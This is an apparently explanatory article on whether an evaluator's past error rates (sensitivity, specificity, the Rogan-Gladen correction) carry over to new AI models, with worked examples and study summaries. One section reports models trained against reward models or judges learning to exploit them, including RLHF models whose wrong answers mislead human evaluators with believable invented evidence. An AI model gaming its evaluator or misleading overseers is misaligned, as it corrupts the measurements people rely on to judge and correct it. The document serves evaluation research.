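# Reusing an evaluator's past reliability estimates for a new model

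## What an evaluator's error rates are and what reusing them assumes

AI developers usually measure a model by giving it a fixed set of tasks and having an *evaluator* mark each output as a pass or a fail. The evaluator may be a person, a program that runs tests, or a second language model, called a judge. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that the resulting pass rates feed directly into release decisions, so a poor evaluator can lead to a bad decision that looks well supported.

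To measure how often an evaluator makes mistakes, a team collects a sample of outputs, gets a verdict on each that it is prepared to treat as correct, and counts how often the evaluator disagrees. These verdicts, called *reference labels*, may come from experts, thorough tests, or some other trusted check. They are expensive, which is why teams use an evaluator and why they tend to collect the labels once and keep them. When a new model arrives, the team therefore knows how its evaluator performed only on outputs from earlier and usually weaker models. Relying too heavily on that knowledge can make the team confident in a wrong estimate for the new model, but discarding it means collecting all the labels again.

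### Counting the errors

Take an invented evaluator that has marked 300 outputs of an earlier model, every one of which also has a reference label. The verdicts and labels together form the *record*:

| | Evaluator passes | Evaluator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Failed outputs | 20 | 180 | 200 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly good outputs that the evaluator passes, here 90 of 100, or 0.90. *Specificity* is the share of truly failed outputs that it rejects, here 180 of 200, also 0.90. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of truly failed outputs that it passes, here 20 of 200, or 0.10, which equals one minus the specificity.

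The *Youden index*, J, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0.80 here. A perfect evaluator has a J of 1. An evaluator that passes good and failed outputs at the same rate has a J of 0, however strict or lenient it is, because its verdicts carry no information about quality. If J is negative, the evaluator passes failed outputs at a higher rate than good ones, and the team would do better to reverse its verdicts.

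An evaluator's accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are right, depends on the mix of outputs it judges. Collot and colleagues give a case with 1,000 labelled outputs, of which 8.3% contain a safety violation. One judge catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless outputs. A rival catches only 57% but clears 92%. Because most outputs are harmless, the rival has the higher accuracy, 0.90 against 0.85. On a set with equal numbers of each kind, the same two judges would swap places, with the rival at about 0.75 and the first judge at 0.81. Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem because each is calculated within one class of output. They are therefore the natural measures to reuse for a new model, whose share of good outputs will almost certainly differ from the old model's.

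### From the pass rate to the accuracy

Suppose the evaluator passes 60% of the new model's outputs. Because the evaluator makes errors, the model's true success rate may not be 60%. Medical screening tests have the same problem. Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and they showed how to adjust it.

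The reasoning takes a few lines of algebra. Call the share of the model's outputs that are truly good its accuracy. Passes come from good outputs that the evaluator rightly accepts and from failed outputs that it wrongly accepts, so on average

pass rate = sensitivity × accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − accuracy).

Collecting the terms that contain the accuracy gives a straight line:

pass rate = (1 − specificity) + J × accuracy.

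With the invented evaluator, a model that got everything wrong would have a pass rate of 10%, and a flawless model would have one of 90%. Between those points, the pass rate rises with the model's true accuracy at a slope of J, which is 0.8 here, so a true gap of ten percentage points between two models would be measured as eight.

The raw pass rate can overstate or understate a model's accuracy, depending on how accurate the model is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70. Its pass rate overstates accuracy below 0.75, where wrongly accepted failures outnumber wrongly rejected successes, and understates accuracy above 0.75, where the reverse is true. For the invented evaluator, whose two error rates are equal, the crossover is at 0.50.

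Solving the line for the accuracy yields the Rogan-Gladen correction:

accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / J.

For the new model, the estimated share of good outputs is (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.625. At that rate, 500 of 800 outputs would be good and 300 would be failures. The evaluator would pass 450 of the good outputs and 30 of the failures. That is 480 of 800, or 60%, which matches the pass rate used in the formula.

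Correcting a pass rate requires both the evaluator's sensitivity and its specificity, so a team that has kept only a summary score such as J cannot do it. The textbook chapter *Binary diagnostic tests* notes that a test with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 has the same J, 0.6, as a test with the two values swapped. Yet a pass rate of 0.60 corrects to 0.50 with the first pair and to 0.83 with the second.

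The formula has no answer when J is 0, and it can return an impossible accuracy, below 0 or above 1. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that an impossible result means no true rate could have produced the observed one with those error rates. If the invented evaluator passed 97% of a large batch of new outputs, its old sensitivity of 0.90 could not be right for them. This check takes no extra work, but it is weak. At a sensitivity of 0.90, a pass rate of 0.60 is compatible with every specificity from 0.40 to 1.

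Small records cause a more ordinary difficulty. If the evaluator has marked n outputs of the new model, and the record holds m₁ good and m₀ failed outputs, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

[ pass rate × (1 − pass rate) / n
+ (1 − accuracy)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀
+ accuracy² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁ ] / J².

Running the evaluator on more outputs shrinks only the first term. Shrinking the other two requires more reference labels, and a low J inflates all three. Edwards and colleagues illustrate this with a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) were positive. An outside study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 0.941 from 221 infected people and its specificity at 0.969 from 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four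 fifths of the variance came from estimating specificity on so few people.

The invented record does better. Even with unlimited new outputs to mark, the standard error on 0.625 is about 2.5 percentage points, which most teams could accept. But the formula accounts only for sampling error in the record. It assumes that the evaluator's error rates on the old model also apply to the new one.

### The assumption behind reuse

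Lee and colleagues write that assumption down. In words, among truly good outputs the chance of a pass is the same in the record as in the new evaluation, and likewise among truly failed ones:

P(verdict | reference label, old model) = P(verdict | reference label, new model).

The simplest way for this to hold is for the verdict to depend only on whether the output is good, with no further influence from the model that wrote it. Nothing in the equation requires the share of good outputs to stay put, and this is the great attraction of the Rogan-Gladen correction. Other ways of using the same record do require it. Suppose the equation holds and the new model's true accuracy is 0.625. The earlier model's was 0.333, with a pass rate of 0.367. Here is what a team would get by carrying over different things:

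| Carried over from the record | Calculation | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the raw pass rate) | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| Accuracy minus pass rate | 0.60 + (0.333 − 0.367) | 0.567 |
| Share of good outputs among passes and among rejections | 0.60 × 0.818 + 0.40 × 0.053 | 0.512 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 | 0.625 |

The third row reuses the share of the earlier model's passes that were good, which was 90 of 110, or 82%. This share doesn't carry over to the new model because it depends on how many failures there are for the evaluator to pass by mistake. The new model has fewer, so 94% of its passes are good. The second row uses the adjustment from prediction-powered inference, a popular method for combining a few reference labels with many machine verdicts. The method works well when the labels come from the model under evaluation, but it goes wrong here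 because they come from another model. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. They held the true accuracy at 0.5 and varied the accuracy in the labelled set from 0.25 to 0.75, and only the estimate built on sensitivity and specificity stayed unbiased.

So the correction still works when a new model fails more or less often, but it may not work when the model fails in different ways. Lee and colleagues defend the assumption that the judge's error rates carry over by noting that teams use the same judge and the same prompt for both datasets. This is a reason to think the judge hasn't changed, but specificity is an average over the failures a model produces, so it can change with the mix of failures even if the judge stays the same.

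Suppose 160 of the 200 failures in the invented record were blatant and the evaluator caught 156 of them, while the other 40 were subtle and it caught 24. These add up to the 180 failures it caught in the record. If half of the new model's failures are subtle, the specificity drops to about 0.79, even though the evaluator catches each kind of failure at the same rate as before.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style and prompt type might affect a judge differently from one dataset to the next. They suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses, correcting within each group and then combining the results. This helps when a team can identify the relevant feature without labels, as it can with length. Sorting failures by subtlety is much harder, because the evaluator is bad at recognising subtle failures.

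Other papers describe the same assumption in different terms. Edwards and colleagues ask for error rates that are "transportable" to the main study. Collot and colleagues list the assumption that error rates are stable across models as a limitation of their analysis. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calls it judge invariance and treats it as something to test. The paper's results give some reason to do so, since one judge's J on biology questions was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's.

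### A new evaluator, new tasks or a new model

Old error rates can go stale for several reasons, and the remedies differ.

The evaluator itself may change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open-weight judges score the same frozen research proposals, so any difference in scores had to come from the judge. The Qwen judge became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation between versions 3.5 and 3.6. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which its predecessor had not done. Error rates measured on a retired judge are therefore a poor guide to those of its replacement. As Fiedler notes, the team can run the new judge on the old labelled outputs and recount the errors, with no further human labelling.

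The tasks may change too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested the same judges on several sets of paired answers, asking them to pick the better answer in each pair. The small model Qwen3-1.7B picked correctly 78% of the time on PandaLM, a broad collection, but 46% of the time on LLMBar, a deliberately adversarial one. The 32-billion-parameter version of the same model scored 77% on PandaLM and 68% on LLMBar. The answers in the two sets also came from different sources, so the tasks may not explain the whole gap. A team that recorded the task for each labelled output can at least use only the labels from tasks like the current ones. If it has no such labels, it needs to collect new ones.

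Reusing error rates is hard when the model under evaluation is new. The evaluator, its prompt and the tasks are unchanged, but nobody has labelled the new model's outputs. Rerunning the evaluator on the old outputs only reproduces the old counts, and using the same tasks doesn't show that the old error rates still hold. The team must either assume that the evaluator errs on the new outputs as it did on the old ones, or label some of the new outputs to check.

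These changes often happen together. A lab may release a new model, move to harder tasks because the old ones have become too easy, and upgrade its judge, all in the same month. Any shift in the error rates then has several possible causes. To learn how the new model affects its evaluator's error rates, a team has to keep the evaluator and the tasks the same, as in the invented case.

### Old counts and new counts

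An *audit* measures the evaluator's error rates on the new model by drawing a sample of the model's outputs and paying for reference labels. Audits are usually small, so the evaluator's past record is worth using too if it is relevant. Bayesian statistics offers a simple way to combine the two.

A beta distribution represents belief about an unknown proportion as a curve over the values from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a / (a + b), and it narrows as a + b grows. For example, Beta(5, 5) and Beta(20, 20) are both centred on one half, but their standard deviations are 0.151 and 0.078 (*Bayes Rules!*, "The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model"). Beta(1, 1) is flat, meaning that every proportion is equally plausible.

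The beta distribution is convenient because it is easy to update with new data. If the *prior* is Beta(a, b) and we observe y successes in n independent trials, the updated belief, or *posterior*, is Beta(a + y, b + n − y), with the successes added to the first parameter and the failures to the second. The posterior mean, (a + y) / (a + b + n), lies between the prior mean and the observed share of successes, and the prior has about the same effect as a + b earlier observations. The lecture notes *Bayesian statistics II* state that the prior matters less as more data is collected.

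Bayes Rules! builds such a prior from old election polls. A candidate's support averaged about 45% in 30 earlier polls, which the book represents as Beta(45, 55). A new poll then finds 30 supporters among 50 voters, so the posterior is Beta(75, 75), with a mean of 50%. The old polls count for only 100 voters, although they presumably questioned many more, because the book chose the prior's width to match how much support had varied from poll to poll.

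An evaluator's specificity is the share of failed outputs it rejects, so each of those rejections counts as a success. The epidemiological calculator Epitools adds the counts to a flat prior, so x successes in n trials become Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1). The record's 180 rejections in 200 failed outputs therefore become Beta(181, 21). If an audit of the new model then finds 30 failed outputs, of which the evaluator rejected 21, adding these to the record gives Beta(202, 30), with a mean of 0.87. Using the flat prior without the record gives Beta(22, 10), with a mean of 0.69.

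Both calculations are equally valid. They give different answers because they add different numbers of the old counts, and choosing how many to add is called *borrowing*. A team can add all 200, none, or, to discount the old record, some number in between at the same nine-to-one ratio. Full borrowing cuts the standard deviation from 0.08 to 0.02, but the extra precision is useful only if the evaluator catches the new model's failures about as often as it caught the old ones.

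## How evaluator error has changed between models

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested whether an evaluator errs equally on different models' outputs by having the same judges evaluate different models on the same tasks.

### Thirty-five coding agents and three fixed judges

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real faults reported in open-source software. An agent, a language model with tools for reading and editing files, tries to fix each fault by writing a patch, a set of changes to the code. The software's own tests then check whether the patch works, and Li used the results as reference labels.

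Li took 250 of the tasks and 35 public submissions, which all used the same simple agent software but differed in models and settings. Three judges (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol) read each fault report and patch and decided whether the patch solved the problem. The judges couldn't run the code, and the prompt didn't name the agent. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding partway through, so Li left it out of the main analysis.

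The agents' success rates ran from 20% to 78%. The judges' false acceptance rates varied even more from agent to agent:

| Judge | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.5% | 65.7% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.5% | 66.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.0% | 40.0% | 69.0% |

GPT-6 Sol passed one in fifty of the failed patches from one agent and more than two in three of those from another. The strongest agent had only about 56 failed patches, so the individual rates are rough, but sampling error can't produce a spread this wide.

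These raw rates depend partly on which tasks each agent failed, and some tasks may produce failures that are harder to spot. Li therefore measured how much more often a judge passed one agent's failed patch than other agents' failed patches for the same fault. The average of this difference over tasks measures how convincing each agent's failures were, and it rose strongly with the agent's success rate. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.83 for Gemini, 0.76 for GPT-5 mini and 0.87 for GPT-6 Sol, with a mean of 0.82. After this adjustment for tasks, false acceptance was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The invented evaluator's false acceptance rate rises by a similar amount, from 0.10 in the record to 0.30 in the audit.

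The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' good patches, so their sensitivity improved. But false acceptance rose faster, so the Youden index fell as the agents got better (mean rank correlation −0.75). The judges became both more lenient and worse at telling good patches from bad ones.

To check that the method wasn't creating the pattern, Li randomly shuffled the verdicts among patches that shared a task and a test result. In 200 shuffles, the average correlations were close to zero, and none came near the real ones.

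Li then ran a follow-up with eight agents from a different family, OpenHands, using the same judges and 250 tasks. The mean correlation with success rate was 0.94 for false acceptance and −0.94 for the Youden index. The correlation for false acceptance stayed above 0.91 when any one agent was left out. Li planned this analysis after seeing the original results but before seeing the new verdicts. The follow-up extends the finding to a second family of agents but not to new tasks.

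An older dataset of web-browsing agents, with expert labels on 1,106 attempts, gives weaker evidence of the same pattern. All 15 automatic evaluators passed the weakest agent's failures less often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 6.7 percentage points on average. They passed the strongest agent's failures more often, by 5.0 percentage points. The dataset has only four agents, too few for the correlation to be statistically significant.

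None of this shows that capability itself causes the change. The public submissions differ in model, developer, date and settings, so something else that tends to accompany capability could be the cause.

The reference labels are imperfect too. A test may reject a sound patch because it requires an exact error message that the fault report never mentioned. If this happened more often to strong agents, more of the judges' apparent false acceptances for those agents would be correct verdicts. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review a sample of patches alongside the maintainers' fix. It disagreed with the test result for 41 of 175 failed patches (23%) that most of the judges had passed. These disagreements were no more common for strong agents than for weak ones, and adjusting for them barely changed the link between success rate and false acceptance. However, GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes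 as the judges, and Li had no human labels to check its reviews against.

### A habit that reversed a comparison

Li's second main dataset, from tau-bench, shows a judge erring in the other direction. Tau-bench tests customer-service agents that talk to a user and change records in an airline's or a shop's database. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each attempted 155 tasks four times. On the shop tasks, Claude succeeded in 71% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62%.

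GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1), although GPT-4o was the worse agent.

The cause seems to have been Claude's habit of calling a tool and sending the customer a message in the same turn, which the agents' written policy forbids. Claude did this in every conversation, and 7.4 times on average in its successful shop conversations, compared with 0.5 times for GPT-4o. The database check doesn't test for this rule, but the judges were prompted to assess whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited the rule in about a third of those rejections, but it never cited the rule when rejecting GPT-4o's successful conversations.

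GPT-6 Sol's strictness is defensible if the team counts following every procedure as part of success, but its verdicts were badly misleading about how often the customer's request was carried out correctly.

The other judges, this time including Claude Opus 5.5, erred in the opposite direction on the same conversations. They passed Claude's failures 17 to 23 points more often than GPT-4o's on the same tasks, and on the shop tasks they exaggerated the better agent's lead. GPT-6 Sol erred mainly in sensitivity, which was about 23 points lower for Claude than for GPT-4o. Yet on the coding tasks, it had shown the strongest tendency to pass better agents' failures.

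### Judges that underrate stronger models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, report a pattern that looks like the reverse of Li's coding result. They collected 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and used one model as the judge, marking the others against its answers. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself and underrate more accurate ones.

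A judge of this kind accepts an answer when it matches its own. It can go wrong by accepting a mistake that it shares, or by rejecting a right answer to a question that it got wrong. So

judged accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions where both give the same wrong answer − share where only the model is right.

When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Accurate models overlapped even more. A weak model shares many of the judge's mistakes and is rarely right where the judge is wrong, so its score comes out too high. A strong model's score comes out too low, since even a perfect model would score no higher than the judge's accuracy.

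This is compatible with Li's finding. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a judge answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and when it and another model are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the judge is right | 560 | 780 |
| Right where the judge is wrong | 40 | 120 |
| Same wrong answer as the judge | 96 | 48 |
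| True accuracy | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| Judged accuracy | 65.6% | 82.8% |
| Sensitivity | 93% | 87% |
| False acceptance rate | 24% | 48% |

The judge overrates the weaker model by 5.6 points and underrates the stronger one by 7.2, yet its false acceptance rate is twice as high for the stronger model. The stronger model gives only 100 wrong answers, so the judge accepts just 48 of them, while it rejects 120 of the model's correct answers. A judge can therefore accept a larger share of a strong model's wrong answers and still give that model too low a score.

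A judge with constant error rates can also overrate weak models and underrate strong ones, as in Lee and colleagues' example, where the crossover is at 0.75. The pattern Kim and colleagues found therefore does not by itself prove that error rates change between models.

The two studies seem to differ on sensitivity. A judge that can only compare answers with its own will reject correct answers it couldn't find itself, and a stronger model will produce more of those. On the coding tasks, the sensitivity of Li's judges rose with the agent's success rate. These judges had a finished patch to read, and recognising a working solution may be easier than writing one.

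Applying any standard adjustment to new models is risky. Li found that, across 20 pairs of successive versions of coding agents, judges overstated the improvement by 2.8 points on average. When one developer's agent moved to a newer setup with more reasoning effort, its tested success rate fell by 0.4 points, but two judges' estimates rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points. A team that had seen only this data might decide to lower every new model's score. In the multiple-choice setting, that would lower the scores of strong models that the judge already underrates. It would also increase GPT-6 Sol's error on the shop tasks if the new model was Claude. Kim and colleagues instead recommend using true labels to measure the errors for each pairing of model and judge.

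### Why error rates differ between models

One reason evaluator error can change between models is that they fail on different tasks, which can change the mix of blatant and subtle failures the evaluator sees. In Li's coding data, the judges were 38 to 48 percentage points less likely to pass a failed patch if all the other agents had solved the task than if none had. Strong agents rarely fail easy tasks, which raises their raw false acceptance rates, on top of the difference Li found within tasks. In the web-browsing data the pattern was reversed, with the language-model judges passing 12% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved and 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent had. Li had predicted from the web data that the coding tasks would follow the same pattern, but they did not. A team therefore cannot assume that harder tasks make failures more convincing.

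Judges that look equally good on one set of tasks can differ on another, as the two Qwen3 judges did on PandaLM and LLMBar. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the labels 84% and 85% of the time on one benchmark, but 66% and 96% of the time on another. A judge could likewise prove less reliable when a new model starts solving a different sort of task.

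Evaluator error also changes with a model's output habits. The tau-bench agents worked on the same tasks under the same policy, but the way one of them organised its turns triggered GPT-6 Sol's errors. Kim and colleagues also found that some judges inflated the scores of models from their own provider, which tend to make the same mistakes as the judges.

The habits that matter on the coding tasks are harder to identify. One plausible candidate is the confident summary that an agent often writes when it finishes, so Li ran a randomised test with 21 agents and 100 tasks. Each judge saw every patch in three versions: alone, with the agent's own closing message, and with a message the same agent had written for a different task. Adding the agent's own message changed false acceptance by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 points for the three judges, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. The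 judges in the main study saw no closing messages, so whatever made the stronger agents' failures convincing was presumably in the code, but Li did not identify it.

### Training against the evaluator

Error rates may also change because a model was trained to satisfy the evaluator or a similar one. Developers often train language models to get higher scores from a *reward model*, an automatic evaluator that imitates human preferences. If the reward model has a flaw, training may teach the language model to exploit it.

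Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training pushes hard against such a score. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model define true quality and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The score from the smaller reward model kept rising, while true quality rose at first and then fell. When the method was to generate many outputs and keep the one with the highest score, true quality followed the curve

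true quality = d × (α − β × d).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at d = α / (2β). Beyond that point, the outputs get worse as the measured score rises. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

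Gao and colleagues also compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gap between measured and true quality was almost the same for both, and true quality peaked at nearly the same d. In this setting, the amount of optimisation affected the gap much more than model size did.

Those experiments tracked average scores and used one model in place of people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the false acceptance rates of human evaluators. People judged outputs from a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training just described, without knowing which version had produced them. On a reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the model had picked the right answer to a question about a long passage. On a programming task, ten students had ten minutes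 to decide whether a program was correct.

| Task and training reward | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. Training barely improved the model's performance on the tasks. Its wrong answers on the reading task had more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that the evaluators wrote. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and still made more mistakes. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual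 correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training setup inflated these results. In the reading task, the software cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage. Training therefore had little chance to reward correct answers but could still reward plausible ones. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but used full passages and a newer language model and made some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They did not repeat the human study.

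The critique does not undermine the finding that people accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers. But it casts doubt on whether ordinary training, with the necessary information available, would produce increases this large. Chandna and his co-authors themselves consider the underlying risk plausible.

Later work has found similar problems in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve from Gao and colleagues to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems, with a fixed language-model judge supplying the reward. In every pairing of model and judge, the judge accepted more wrong answers as training went on, though better judges were generally fooled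 less. The models' accuracy stayed roughly flat or fell.

The quality of the evaluator and its training data seem to determine how much optimisation it can withstand. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of human-style comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the limit on how far the language model may move, on the scale of d². Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation brings no more gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Because M enters through its logarithm, supporting even a little more optimisation takes a lot more data.

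Evaluator error also depends on the type of judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models severely exploited judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first. Models trained against reasoning judges, however, kept improving when scored by a separate, stronger judge. That judge was also a language model, so it may have missed flaws that people would catch.

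How far a team can trust its past reliability estimates depends partly on whether the new model's training used the team's evaluator or a closely related one. If it did, and the earlier models' training did not, the specificity estimated from those models is probably too high for the new one. The size of the overestimate depends on the evaluator and on how strongly the training optimized against it.

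### Medical tests and the patients they are used on

Medical researchers have faced the same question about their tests for decades. Introductory teaching often treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of a test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls them "inherently stable", but notes that features of the population can make them vary. Li cites two medical papers on how these rates fail to carry over between populations: *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* by Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), and *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* by Leeflang and colleagues (2013).

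*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* explains one way this happens. Suppose a disease is a matter of degree, and people count as ill above some threshold. Specialists mostly see patients whom another doctor already suspects of having the disease. The ill patients tend to lie well above the threshold, and many of the others lie only just below it. In general practice, the ill are closer to the threshold and the healthy are further from it. A test developed on the specialists' patients will therefore typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity when general practitioners use it for screening. In the article's simulation, both rates varied by as much as 30%.

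The same reasoning applies to AI outputs, with quality in place of disease severity and a pass in place of a positive test. A better model's outputs are higher in quality, so its successes are further above the threshold and its failures are closer to it. The evaluator should then pass a larger share of both, which raises its sensitivity and lowers its specificity. Li found both changes on the coding tasks, although the data do not show that near misses were the reason.

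The comparison fits the customer-service agents less well, because GPT-6 Sol's objection to Claude's habit depended little on how close Claude came to completing the request. The medical explanation also assumes that patients don't adapt to the test, but a model may have learned during training what its evaluator tends to accept.

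## What goes wrong when old error rates are applied unchanged

Teams often take the sensitivity and specificity unchanged from the record, combine them with the new model's pass rate, and report the result. This is full borrowing, and its attraction is its low cost. As Fiedler points out, adding a model then requires running the evaluator on its outputs, but no further human labelling.

For the invented evaluator, full borrowing gave the new model an accuracy of 0.625. That figure relied on the old specificity of 0.90, but in the audit the evaluator rejected only 21 of 30 failures, or 70%. If its true specificity on the new model is 0.70 and its sensitivity is still 0.90, the 60% pass rate corrects to (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.50, and full borrowing overstated the accuracy by 12.5 percentage points.

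### The size of the error

If the old rates still held, the new model's pass rate would be the old false acceptance rate plus old J × accuracy. But good outputs now pass at the new sensitivity and failures at the new false acceptance rate, so the actual pass rate differs from this by

shift = change in sensitivity × accuracy + change in false acceptance rate × (1 − accuracy).

Full borrowing subtracts the old false acceptance rate from the pass rate and divides by the old J. This leaves

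estimate = accuracy + shift / old J.

The error is therefore the shift divided by the old J. In the example, the false acceptance rate rose by 0.20 and half of the new model's outputs are failures, so the shift is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. Dividing by the old J of 0.80 gives the error of 0.125.

The raw pass rate of 0.60 was closer to the true accuracy of 0.50 than the corrected figure was. The corrected figure's standard error of about 2.5 points gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.67, which excludes the true accuracy. A larger record would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong value, because the error doesn't come from sampling.

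The same shift causes a much larger error when the evaluator is weaker. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.65, J is 0.30. When the false acceptance rate also rises by 0.20, from 0.35 to 0.55, a model with a true accuracy of 0.50 again gets a pass rate of 0.60, but full borrowing now gives an estimate of (0.60 + 0.65 − 1) / 0.30 = 0.83. A 0.10 increase in the pass rate therefore produces an error of 0.33 in the estimated accuracy.

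The new model's accuracy determines which error rate matters more. If 90% of its outputs are good and J is 0.80, a rise of 0.20 in the false acceptance rate inflates the estimated accuracy by only 2.5 points, because the evaluator has few bad outputs to accept. A fall of 0.20 in sensitivity lowers the estimate by 22.5 points. For a very capable model, the greater risk is therefore an evaluator that rejects good work.

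Changes in sensitivity and false acceptance can offset or reinforce each other. When sensitivity falls and false acceptance rises, the resulting errors partly cancel, and the estimate can even be correct although the evaluator has become worse at telling good outputs from bad. On Li's coding tasks, both rates rose with the agent's success rate, so both changes pushed the estimates for stronger agents upwards.

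Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, prove the same formula for judges that are not told which agent they are assessing. Such a judge's error rates can still differ between agents. For example, it may err more on long attempts, and one agent may produce more of them. They cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench, the expert-labelled web-browsing dataset, in which three judges had sensitivities of 0.84 to 0.88 on the shortest third of attempts but only 0.18 to 0.48 on the longest. When error rates were estimated without the agent under evaluation, the resulting estimates of its success rate were off by between −18.6 and +9.7 points. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis, and they note that it doesn't show that length alone is the cause.

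Full borrowing was also tested on four partly simulated agents. The correction used the exact old error rates, which removed sampling error from the record. The estimate was still off by as much as 24.5 points for one agent, the 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time, and the method never recovered the correct ranking in 250 runs. Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict does not reliably fix the problem. It makes the judge's usual verdict in each case more consistent, whether that verdict is right or wrong, so the error can grow or shrink.

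### Comparing two models

An error of 12.5 points is serious when a team is scoring one model, and it can easily reverse a comparison between two. Suppose a rival model has a true accuracy of 0.55 and the evaluator's old error rates hold for it exactly. Its pass rate is 0.54, which corrects to 0.55. The new model's true accuracy is 0.50, but its corrected score is 0.625. The team would conclude that the new model leads by 7.5 points when it trails by 5.

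The correction can't repair this mistake, because it uses the same error rates for both models. The false acceptance rate drops out when one corrected score is subtracted from the other, leaving

corrected gap = gap in pass rates / J.

Dividing the raw gap of 0.06 by J = 0.80 gives a corrected gap of 0.075. As long as J is positive, this division cannot change which model is ahead, so if the raw verdicts favour the wrong model, the correction widens that model's lead. The sampling error in the pass rates grows by the same factor, so a wrong lead that looked statistically convincing tends to remain so unless J is very uncertain.

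Teams often have labels for the current model but none for its challenger. Fiedler notes that the current model's corrected score then has no systematic error, so all the systematic error in the challenger's score remains in the difference between the two scores. If the evaluator's behaviour had shifted equally on both models, the errors would cancel.

A different statistical method does not avoid the division by J. With shared error rates, the gap in pass rates is J times the true gap, and any method that recovers the true gap from the verdicts must undo that shrinkage. Fiedler demonstrates this with PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference that puts an adjustable weight on the verdicts. With labels from the old model only, the estimate is

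old accuracy + weight × (new pass rate − old pass rate).

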